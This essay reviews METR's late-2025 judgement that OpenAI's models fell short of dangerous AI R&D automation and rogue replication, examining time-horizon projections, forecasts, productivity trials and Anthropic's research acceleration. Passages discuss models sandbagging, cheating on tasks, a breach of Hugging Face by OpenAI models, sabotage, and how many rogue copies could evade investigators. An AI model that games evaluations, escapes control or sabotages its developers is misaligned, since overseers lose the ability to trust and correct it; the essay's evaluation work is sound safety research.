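Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR uses the access and tokens it gets from AI companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company unhappy with the findings of one evaluation could refuse access for the next. Anthropic itself says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. The donations METR receives make it largely independent financially, but operational independence is harder for any organisation that needs unreleased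 models to do its work.

METR has nevertheless criticised companies in public. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk through automated research (METR, 2026). It agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) later examined Anthropic's case on misalignment. Anthropic had the right to veto this review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This record is good evidence that METR does not simply repeat what companies tell it, but it does not rule out subtler influence,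 such as an evaluator choosing questions that a company will agree to answer.

METR defends these arrangements on largely practical grounds. It sees value in developers being able to share technical details in confidence, and thinks it reasonable for them to check a report for accidental leaks. It also wanted to try out methods of outside evaluation without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. Without these arrangements, METR would have had to judge GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 with neither the model's written reasoning nor any answers from OpenAI, and could have said little about whether the model was sandbagging.

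Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, set a higher standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but as far as possible should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, others can tell which of them are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

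A company that will not allow publication could still show the evidence to a public body in confidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, urged the US Congress to obtain the full Anthropic study, by subpoena if necessary. In Britain, a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted version. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity did not justify refusing to share the report with a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

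## Projecting the horizon forward to cover unreleased models

OpenAI's assurances in November 2025 concerned a model it was about to release. When a developer is about to release a model, it may already have a stronger one that only its own staff can use, and both of METR's threat models could begin with that internal model. AI R&D automation would happen inside the company, where the researchers and computing power are. A model could also attempt rogue replication from the company's computers before any customer had access to it. METR therefore focused its assessment on an upper limit for what OpenAI might build over the next six months, with the measured horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the starting point.

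### METR's calculation

METR began with the hierarchical bootstrap that it also uses for confidence intervals. It used each resample of the tasks to estimate both a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past few years. It kept the two estimates paired because their errors are linked. A resample with unusually easy tasks lengthens every model's horizon, so combining a horizon from one resample with a growth rate from another could produce a pair that no single set of tasks would give.

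METR then dated the horizon 60 days before the model's release, in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally, and projected the growth forward from there. For each future date it took the 97.5th percentile of the resamples, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026.

Within each resample, the growth follows a simple formula:

H(t) = H₀ · 2^((t + lead) / D)

H₀ is the measured horizon, t is the time since release, lead is the developer's head start with unreleased models, and D is the doubling time. METR published its estimate on 19 November 2025, five months before the middle of April. Adding the 60-day lead gives about seven months of growth. If horizons double every seven months, the formula gives one doubling, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 5 hours 24 minutes.

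The worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes is nearly five times the measured horizon, or 2.3 doublings. From the central estimate, the horizon of OpenAI's models would have had to double every three months to reach the worst case. But the true starting horizon could have been longer. The table applies the formula to the central estimate and to the top of METR's confidence interval.

| Doubling time | Horizon in mid-April, from 2 h 42 min | Horizon in mid-April, from 5 h 50 min |
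|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5 h 24 min | 11 h 40 min |
| 4 months | 9 h 5 min | 19 h 37 min |
| 3.6 months | 10 h 24 min | 22 h 27 min |
| 3 months | 13 h 36 min | 29 h 24 min |

The last column shows the worst case METR's method would give if the doubling time were known exactly, since 5 hours 50 minutes is the 97.5th percentile of the starting horizon. METR's actual result of 13 hours 25 minutes would correspond to a doubling time of almost six months. METR called its extrapolation aggressive, but it was less cautious about the rate of growth than about the measurement. With a fixed doubling time of four months, the worst case would have been just under 20 hours.

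METR acknowledged that there are many ways to extrapolate, and said that most "within-model" methods, which assume growth continues as before, give an upper limit below 20 hours. It therefore used 20 hours as its ceiling. It judged that even this level was too low for either threat model, for reasons that depend on what agents can do outside benchmarks.

METR guessed the 60-day lead before OpenAI had shared any information about it. OpenAI's confidential information later made METR more confident in the 20-hour ceiling. If horizons double every four months, each additional 60 days of lead multiplies the worst case by 1.4, so a lead of four months instead of two would raise it to about 19 hours.

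### Which doubling time to use

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and saw signs that growth had sped up in 2024. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon fell between the predictions of the seven-month trend and a more recent four-month trend. It was within the 95% confidence interval of both, so it did not settle which rate was right.

When METR introduced its larger task suite in January 2026, it estimated the doubling time over several periods.

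| Models included | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure for the whole period stayed the same partly because METR had not retested the pre-2023 models and used their old horizons in both columns. Growth looks much faster in the more recent periods, but those estimates cover fewer models and depend more on which tasks METR used. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

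The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* translates these rates into yearly growth. A seven-month doubling time makes horizons about 3.3 times as long each year, and a 3.5-month doubling time makes them about ten times as long. Over a seven-month projection, horizons would double at the slower rate and quadruple at the faster one.

The speed-up is probably not just an effect of METR's choice of tasks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index of many benchmarks began rising 90% faster in April 2024. It also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with AI companies' greater use of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success at tasks.

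This matters for the November projection because METR estimated growth from several years of OpenAI's models. If the pace changed in 2024, that estimate averages a slower period with a faster one, and the faster one is the better guide to the next six months. METR's general case for an exponential curve is that it fits the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise to infinity at a definite date. That is a good reason to use an exponential, but it doesn't determine how many years of data METR should use to estimate the growth rate.

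### OpenAI's models up to April 2026

The projection can be compared with what METR measured afterwards. These horizons all come from the 228-task suite and count cheating as failure.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 3 h 57 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5 h 42 min |

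GPT-5.2 had the longest horizon, at about half of 13 hours 25 minutes, and OpenAI's next two models did not exceed it.

The new task suite makes GPT-5.2's result look closer to the worst case than it was. The change of suite alone raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by 46%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 57 minutes. Scaled up by the same proportion, the worst case becomes about 19 hours 40 minutes, three times GPT-5.2's horizon. Measured on the same tasks, OpenAI's best horizon grew by a factor of 1.66 in the five months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is close to the old pace of one doubling every seven months.

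The comparison is less reassuring once measurement uncertainty is included. *2026-02-05 Daily Ai News* (Dan, 2026) gives METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.2 as 3 hours 20 minutes to 17 hours 30 minutes. METR's worst case was also the upper end of a range that included measurement error, so it is reasonable to compare the two upper ends. GPT-5.2's is above the original worst case, only a month after METR made the projection, and a little below the scaled one. The interval predates METR's correction of March 2026, which lowered recent horizons somewhat.

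The comparison with the projection also depends on how METR scores cheating. Smith, writing for an AI news site, reports that GPT-5.4's horizon rises from about 5.7 hours to about 13 hours if successful cheats count as successes. The higher figure would bring a public model almost to the original worst case, but it would not be a fair test of the projection, because METR counted GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheats as failures when it calculated the starting point.

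METR also did not measure every model OpenAI released. In May 2026 it still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

A bigger difficulty is that the ceiling was meant to cover unreleased OpenAI models, so METR's public measurements can test it only indirectly. If OpenAI has equally capable models about 60 days before release, then GPT-5.6 Sol, released in late June, shows roughly what the company had in late April. eWEEK's July 2026 report on the test gives Sol's horizon as 11.3 hours when cheating counts as failure, which is below both versions of the worst case. The projection therefore held under the scoring rule METR used to make it, but Sol's result changes too much with the treatment of cheating to support a much broader conclusion.

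Even if the projection had clearly held, that would have been only modest evidence for the method, because an upper limit at the 97.5th percentile should hold in 39 cases out of 40, and it would hold even more often if the method overestimated future progress. METR had been making forward projections for only about eight months at the time, and it said the trend might turn out to be less informative than it hoped.

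### Anthropic's faster growth

METR's ceiling applied only to OpenAI, and the time horizons of Anthropic's models grew much faster over the same months. On the 228-task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months later, a doubling time of a little over two months. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released in April, had a horizon of "likely at least 16 hours", and added a notice that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

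METR could therefore no longer say with confidence that every leading developer's models had time horizons below 20 hours. This did not make the projection for OpenAI wrong, but it shows a limit of assessing one company at a time, because catastrophic harm from Anthropic's models would be just as serious even though OpenAI's had improved more slowly.

The starting point explains part of the difference. METR's worst case for OpenAI allowed the horizon to grow by a factor of nearly five. The same growth from Opus 4.5's horizon gives about 26.5 hours. It is unclear whether Mythos Preview exceeded that, because METR could give only a lower bound for its horizon. If METR had written a projection for Anthropic in November, its worst case would probably have been above 20 hours, and METR would have needed a different argument that the company's next models were safe.

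### Forecasts that were too low

People who followed the trend closely also underestimated how fast horizons would grow in 2026. In an informal poll after METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR staff gave an average probability of 68% (12 respondents) that the longest 50% horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% (10 respondents) that it would exceed 32 hours. They gave around a 60% chance that METR would still be able to report a comparable number.

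These answers imply a median slightly above 20 hours. One reader objected that this was far above the trend, and a seven-month doubling time starting from 2 hours 42 minutes does give only about 10 hours by the end of 2026. So METR's staff expected faster growth than the long-run rate. Even so, they put the chance that no model would pass 16 hours all year at about one in three, and Mythos Preview probably reached 16 hours in April.

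*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar mistake. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Extending the long-run trend from Opus 4.5's horizon of roughly five hours gave a little less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised the forecast because recent growth might be faster than that trend. Opus 4.6 came out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours if anyone could measure it.

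Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, since the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and found Opus 4.6's results on individual tasks more persuasive. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

The revised forecast may have been too high. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. With six weeks of the year left, this is above Cotra's January median but within the original range and well short of 100 hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks are different, and the same model could have a shorter horizon on a harder set.

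Forecasts for individual companies were both too low and too high. In February, one forecaster asked followers on Twitter to predict the horizons of two new models before METR published them. Respondents expected OpenAI to stay ahead, with average predictions of 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. An evaluator who applies the industry's average growth rate to a single developer can make the same error. One who uses only the developer's own history, as METR did, may miss that the company is beginning to catch up or pull away.

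### If the trend breaks

METR's projection assumed no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no especially large increase in computing power. Under that assumption, a horizon above 20 hours was unlikely, even after METR allowed for chance in the task results and for a range of past growth rates. METR did not estimate how likely the assumption was to hold.

That probability could easily matter more than everything METR calculated. Let b be the chance of a break in the trend during the six months. The overall chance of exceeding the ceiling is then

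P(above 20 h) = (1 − b) · p₀ + b · p₁

where p₀ is the chance of exceeding it without a break and p₁ the chance of exceeding it with one. METR's calculation concerns only p₀, which should be below 2.5% if the model of growth is right. Suppose, purely for illustration, that b is 10% and that half of all breaks would be large enough. Breaks would then contribute 5 percentage points to the total, and ordinary growth at most 2.25. A better measurement of the current model would reduce only the smaller part.

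Some increases in pace would still leave the horizon below the ceiling. Suppose OpenAI's horizons had been doubling every four months and then sped up by 40%, as Epoch AI found for METR's horizons in 2024. Seven months of growth at the new rate would take the central estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 14 hours 45 minutes. If the pace had doubled instead, the estimate would have reached over 30 hours.

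According to the study that METR published in November 2026, the pace of progress at Anthropic seems to have roughly doubled. Mowshowitz reports that the comparison is with March 2024 to October 2025, that the uncertainty range is about 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR thinks AI's own contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration. The faster period therefore began about a month before METR made its projection for OpenAI, but METR identified it a year later, using internal data it did not have in 2025. So a developer can leave the trend well before an outside evaluator can tell. The Anthropic result does not show that OpenAI's progress had doubled too, and the horizons of OpenAI's public models suggest that it had not, at least up to April.

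Before METR published that finding, *METR time horizons now 10x year* had predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had progressed quickly by expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, and could not continue once it took up a large share of their computing power. The post also considered that AI might instead speed up AI research, and estimated that research would become about twice as fast once horizons reached around six months of human work, in early 2028. METR's finding at Anthropic suggests that a speedup of about that size came with much shorter horizons, which counts against relying on a slowdown to keep future models under a ceiling.

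Cotra describes another way an exponential projection could fail, even without a breakthrough in the models themselves. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long project is fairly easy to divide, and a project that would take years nearly always has to be divided. If agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, for example, a manager agent might split a much larger project into pieces of that size and assign them to other agents. The length of project that AI could handle would then jump instead of doubling at regular intervals. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might take two months. But she thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

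Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such projections greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam compared horizons at 80% reliability, extrapolated from benchmark scores, with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times the central estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. The 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on Epoch AI's index into hours, not from a METR measurement. If Naam is right about the growth rate, though, METR's ceiling was more conservative than it appears for ordinary work inside an AI company.

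Past horizons cannot show that the trend is about to break, so METR hoped to use developers' plans and set up ways to detect a break early. A company knows when it is about to train a model with far more computing power, and its researchers may see an unusual result months before an outside evaluator can test a checkpoint.

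## From hours on software tasks to a judgement about danger

A 20-hour ceiling is useful in a safety argument only if 20 hours is too short for either AI R&D automation or rogue replication. METR obtained the ceiling by extrapolating past growth. No formula connects that number to either danger, so METR compared the abilities it expected the model to have with what each danger would require, relying heavily on its experience of how earlier agents performed outside tests.

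### Why METR judged 20 hours too short

By definition, a model with a 50% horizon of 20 hours would fail at least half the time on longer tasks. METR gave five examples of projects that would take an expert software engineer more than 20 hours. Two existed only as ideas: rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it, and running a language model on servers so that it keeps working through hardware failures. The other three, which METR had partly or fully built, were a program that plays ultimate tic-tac-toe optimally, the stargazing program and a text adventure game written to a specification.

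GPT-5.1-Codex-Max attempted the stargazing program and the adventure game five times each and failed every time. These ten failures are consistent with METR's view but are only weak evidence for it. The curve fitted to the model's results gives it about a 16% chance of completing a 20-hour task. If the attempts were independent, a model with that chance would still fail all ten about 17% of the time. But a model usually gets the same result each time it repeats a task, so the ten attempts are closer to two observations, and the chance of failing both projects is about 70%. The failures therefore don't show whether the model can do one in six such projects or none.

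METR also expected agents at the ceiling to be unreliable on work that takes a person about a day. Its examples were building an expert player for a new board game, devising an attack that fools an image classifier, and restoring a small language model after someone shuffled its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words.

This unreliability matters for AI R&D automation because someone has to check the work. METR estimated that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time that writing it would have taken, at least in some areas. Suppose a program would take a researcher ten hours to write. If an AI writes it instantly and the researcher spends one hour checking it, the work goes ten times as fast. If checking takes an hour and a half, the speed-up is less than sevenfold. And if the researcher spends half the working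 day on tasks other than coding, and AI doesn't help with those, even instant and perfect code can only double the researcher's speed. METR concluded that a tenfold speed-up would require close to full automation of engineering, with very little human oversight.

Evidence from companies supports the idea that the need for review limits the productivity gains from AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. The limit from METR's arithmetic applies to a company that keeps checking AI-written code in detail, but one that is racing a competitor might review less and accept more bugs to go faster.

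For rogue replication, METR put more weight on reliability. Investigators would respond to whatever the AI did, so METR expected rogue replication to require much more complex operations and much greater reliability than its test tasks. Small failure rates add up quickly over many steps. If an agent gets each of 20 necessary steps right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes the sequence only 36% of the time.

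### Whether tests overstate what agents can do

METR treated its projected horizon as a rough upper limit on real-world ability because agents had rarely done as well in practice as in tests. If this gap persists, a model with a measured horizon of 20 hours would have a shorter horizon on real-world work, which gives the safety argument some margin for error.

METR's main experimental evidence for the gap was a trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed tasks that the project needed and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers chose the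 tasks before the flip, they could not make AI look better by splitting a job into smaller pieces or counting extra lines of code.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

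This was a hard setting for an AI to be useful in. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew them well. People who know a project work on it much faster than newcomers, so an AI can save them much less time. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI is useless in other settings or that future models won't speed up these same developers. For METR's argument, the trial shows that a model with a horizon of about an hour on benchmark tasks may not save an expert any time, but it can't show how much time a model with a 20-hour horizon would save.

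A second trial, which METR (2026) began in August 2025, had less clear results. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, with more than 800 tasks in total. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer admitted to avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task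 had taken. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, partly supports METR's explanation. TFD estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the withheld tasks were mostly of that kind, their absence lowered the average. The highest estimate for any single developer was 25%, far below a tenfold speed-up, but the trial was missing many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

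In its progress report for that winter, METR wrote that recent models "cause material acceleration" of software developers. Three months earlier, METR had cited the first trial as evidence of little or no benefit. A tenfold speed-up was still far away. But the trial had measured models from early 2025, and METR had used it to judge models that OpenAI might build by spring 2026.

METR (2025) also ran an agent on a small set of tasks from the first trial. The agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

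METR (2026) then studied the problem on a larger scale. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for problems from SWE-bench Verified, without being told who or what had written them. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already adopted. After adjusting for this baseline, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the automated tests.

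The stricter standard shortened the time horizons that METR calculated from these tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from about 50 minutes to about 8, and GPT-5's from 39 minutes to 2. METR thinks the direction and rough size of this effect are sound, but the exact horizons are unstable because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths. METR also doesn't interpret the rejections as a fundamental limit on ability, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. It expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults that led to rejection.

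An evaluator can't simply divide a 20-hour horizon by six to allow for this effect. Some maintainers rejected patches because the code did not solve the problem or broke something else, and these faults would hinder an AI in either threat model. Others objected because the code was wordy or didn't follow the project's style. A rogue AI does not need anyone to approve the style of its code, and an AI researcher may not care about style in a program written for a single experiment.

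Real-world performance has also improved since METR wrote its November report. In July 2026, OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's defences. Breaking into a company is only part of rogue replication, but the incident makes it risky to assume that later agents will always do worse against real opponents than in tests.

### If the horizon says little about real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's horizons are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers or become dangerous. Witkin starts from differences that METR itself had listed between its tasks and real ones. A program scores METR's tasks, so they can't require much open-ended judgement. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, rarely has to ration a limited resource, and seldom makes a single mistake that has serious consequences. Its surroundings change little unless the agent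 changes them.

METR also rated its tasks of a minute or more for 16 kinds of "messiness" that make real work harder. In the results Witkin cites, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result, but the figure doesn't separate the effect of messiness from that of length. If the messier tasks also took people longer, models would have failed some of them even without the messiness.

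Witkin criticises the human times even more harshly. METR recruited many of the people it timed through its staff's professional contacts, and collected about three successful attempts per HCAST task. It paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work, and offered bonuses for speed that most of them were unlikely to win. Witkin also estimates that nearly two-thirds of the HCAST tasks in the original suite carried some risk that models had seen the task or its solution in training.

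Witkin disputes the common reply that the growth trend holds even if the human times are wrong, arguing that the errors probably differ between short and long tasks. An expert might do a "long" task much faster than METR's contractors did but save little time on a short one. Real progress would then have been slower than the chart shows.

Most of Witkin's criticisms imply that METR's horizons are too long. If they are, the models are weaker than METR assumed, which strengthens the inability argument. But Witkin also goes further, claiming that the benchmark is too noisy to support any meaningful conclusion. Anyone who accepted that claim could not use a low horizon as reassurance or a high one as a warning.

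The evidence favours the milder criticism. Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes people is closely related to how hard it is for AI, which would be surprising if the human times were mostly noise. As a commenter on Witkin's article put it, the useful question is how much the graph should change one's mind, and the answer isn't zero. Even so, the missing features Witkin lists are a serious problem for METR's conclusion about rogue replication, where an AI would face opponents, mistakes with serious consequences and changing surroundings. The time horizon is therefore much more indirect evidence about that danger than about AI research, which involves a lot of programming.

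### Partial automation, cheap attempts and teams of agents

Other critics think that danger could arrive before an agent can do long tasks dependably. METR itself made part of this case in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 and objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. The objection also applies to METR's reasoning of November 2025. METR's definition of AI R&D automation includes a tenfold speed-up of researchers and any other route to a rapid intelligence explosion, but its arithmetic about code review rules out only the tenfold speed-up.

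Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimated how large such a partial speed-up might already be. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI and that AI did not help with the other half. In a standard economic model of production, the speed-up of a researcher is then

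U = M^β

where M is the increase in code output and β is the share of time once spent on coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8. The answer barely changes if coding and other research work are somewhat better or worse substitutes for each other than the formula assumes.

The main doubt is whether eight times as much code has eight times the value. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If AI inflates Anthropic's code by the same factor, the true increase is about 4.4-fold and the speed-up falls to around two. People also use AI to write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. After allowing for such problems, Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5.

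This is the closest thing available to a test of METR's ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model Anthropic announced that spring, probably had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Kwa estimated that coding agents had made the company's researchers two or three times as fast, not ten. By the same formula, a tenfold speed-up from coding alone would require 100 times as much code. METR's judgement about 20 hours looks reasonable by this measure, although Kwa's estimate leaves out any help with the non-coding half of the work.

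Kwa nevertheless finds a smaller speed-up alarming, because research also depends on computing power, which has been tripling every year. Suppose a company's computing power grew eightfold in two years while AI made its researchers 3.5 times as fast. Kwa calculates that research would then advance about five times as fast, but AI itself would account for only a doubling. An evaluator who watches only for a tenfold speed-up of researchers could miss that acceleration.

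An unreliable agent can also be dangerous if it can be run cheaply many times. METR describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that AI can replace with a 50% success rate. An employee who failed at half of all day-long assignments would waste a day's pay with each failure, but an agent's failed attempt may cost a few dollars. Where a program can check whether a result is good, such as a faster algorithm or a working way into a computer, someone can run the agent many times and keep the attempt that works.

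With a 16% chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success 83% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller because models tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. Repetition helps most on tasks where a model's results vary between attempts and answers are easy to check. It helps less with choosing a research question, because a bad choice may take months to show.

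Many attempts could matter even more for rogue replication. METR considered how dependable an agent's operations would need to be, but a population of copies can survive even if nearly every copy fails. If each of 100 copies independently had a 2% chance of securing its own computing power, there would be an 87% chance that at least one succeeded and could then try to multiply again. The copies probably would not fail independently, though, because investigators who caught one would learn how to look for the rest, and a hundred simultaneous attempts are easier to notice than one. How much the possibility of many attempts weakens METR's conclusion depends on how quickly people would respond, which a test of software tasks does not measure.

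AI companies are also better placed than outside evaluators to run large teams of agents. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that companies can do much more than the public with the same models because they use something like 10,000 times as much computing power, a number he offers as a rough impression. If it's even approximately right, METR's tests of single agents are much closer to ordinary use than to what a company could do if it devoted much of its computing power to one research project.

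### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, which used the company's own version of Epoch AI's benchmark index, provides more direct evidence of AI's effect on research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

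The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests the lower figure could mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

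METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. Much of the supporting evidence is redacted. Lorica adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how well the result applies to more complicated work.

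Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains its two conditions: Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's automation of research must be a plausible cause. Anthropic had said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted study, concluded from the public version that the company had already crossed it.

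METR's own wording was more cautious and concerned an earlier date. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR considered it plausible that the company's models as of 15 July had already crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Brinsa reports that METR had calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the risk report. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's "less than two".

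Doubling overall progress differs from METR's criterion of making researchers more than ten times as fast. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and part of each new model's improvement comes from training it with more computing power, which faster researchers don't provide. To double the overall pace, AI must therefore speed up researchers by more than a factor of two.

It is uncertain how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which makes the pace of research proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, research goes twice as fast when researchers are about 3.5 times as fast. Cotra separates the growth of training compute from improvements in methods. To double overall progress, researchers would have to improve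 methods perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally, researchers would have to be four to nine times as fast, which is the square of that factor. Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers would have to become faster still to maintain the new pace. By November 2026 they might need to be about ten times as fast as without AI.

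| Estimate | Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of research or overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa, Anthropic's code output in spring 2026 | about 2.8 | about 1.8 |
| Kwa, using Greenblatt's formula | about 3.5 | 2 |
| Cotra, when the acceleration begins | 4 to 9 | 2 |
| Cotra, after several months of acceleration | about 10 | 2 |
| METR's 2025 criterion, using Greenblatt's formula | 10 | about 3.5 |

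By Cotra's estimate, Anthropic had roughly reached METR's criterion for AI R&D automation within a year of the November 2025 report, but by Greenblatt's formula it was still well short. The same measured doubling is compatible with both because nobody knows how much extra progress faster researchers produce when experiments and computing power don't speed up too.

Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. It is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff have informally reported, but self-reports can be wrong. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI made them 20% faster when it slowed them down. Anthropic's staff may judge better because they have far more experience with AI tools, but their answers are still weak evidence for a figure that comes mostly from assumptions about the inputs to research.

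None of this contradicts METR's conclusion about OpenAI's models up to spring 2026. As late as April, Anthropic described its own acceleration as well short of a doubling and concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. METR has since begun to test research judgement. But Cotra's estimate would put the dangerous level for AI R&D automation not far above the 20-hour ceiling. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the longest horizon of a public model at 27 hours on harder tasks, and Anthropic's internal models may have had longer horizons. If those internal models had already made researchers ten times as fast, the dangerous level was within a few doublings of the ceiling, and perhaps within one. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the following year.

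### Sabotage that takes less than a day

The November 2025 report also left out sabotage inside AI companies, except where a model might tamper with evidence about itself. METR acknowledged that undetected sabotage could make a later takeover harder to prevent.

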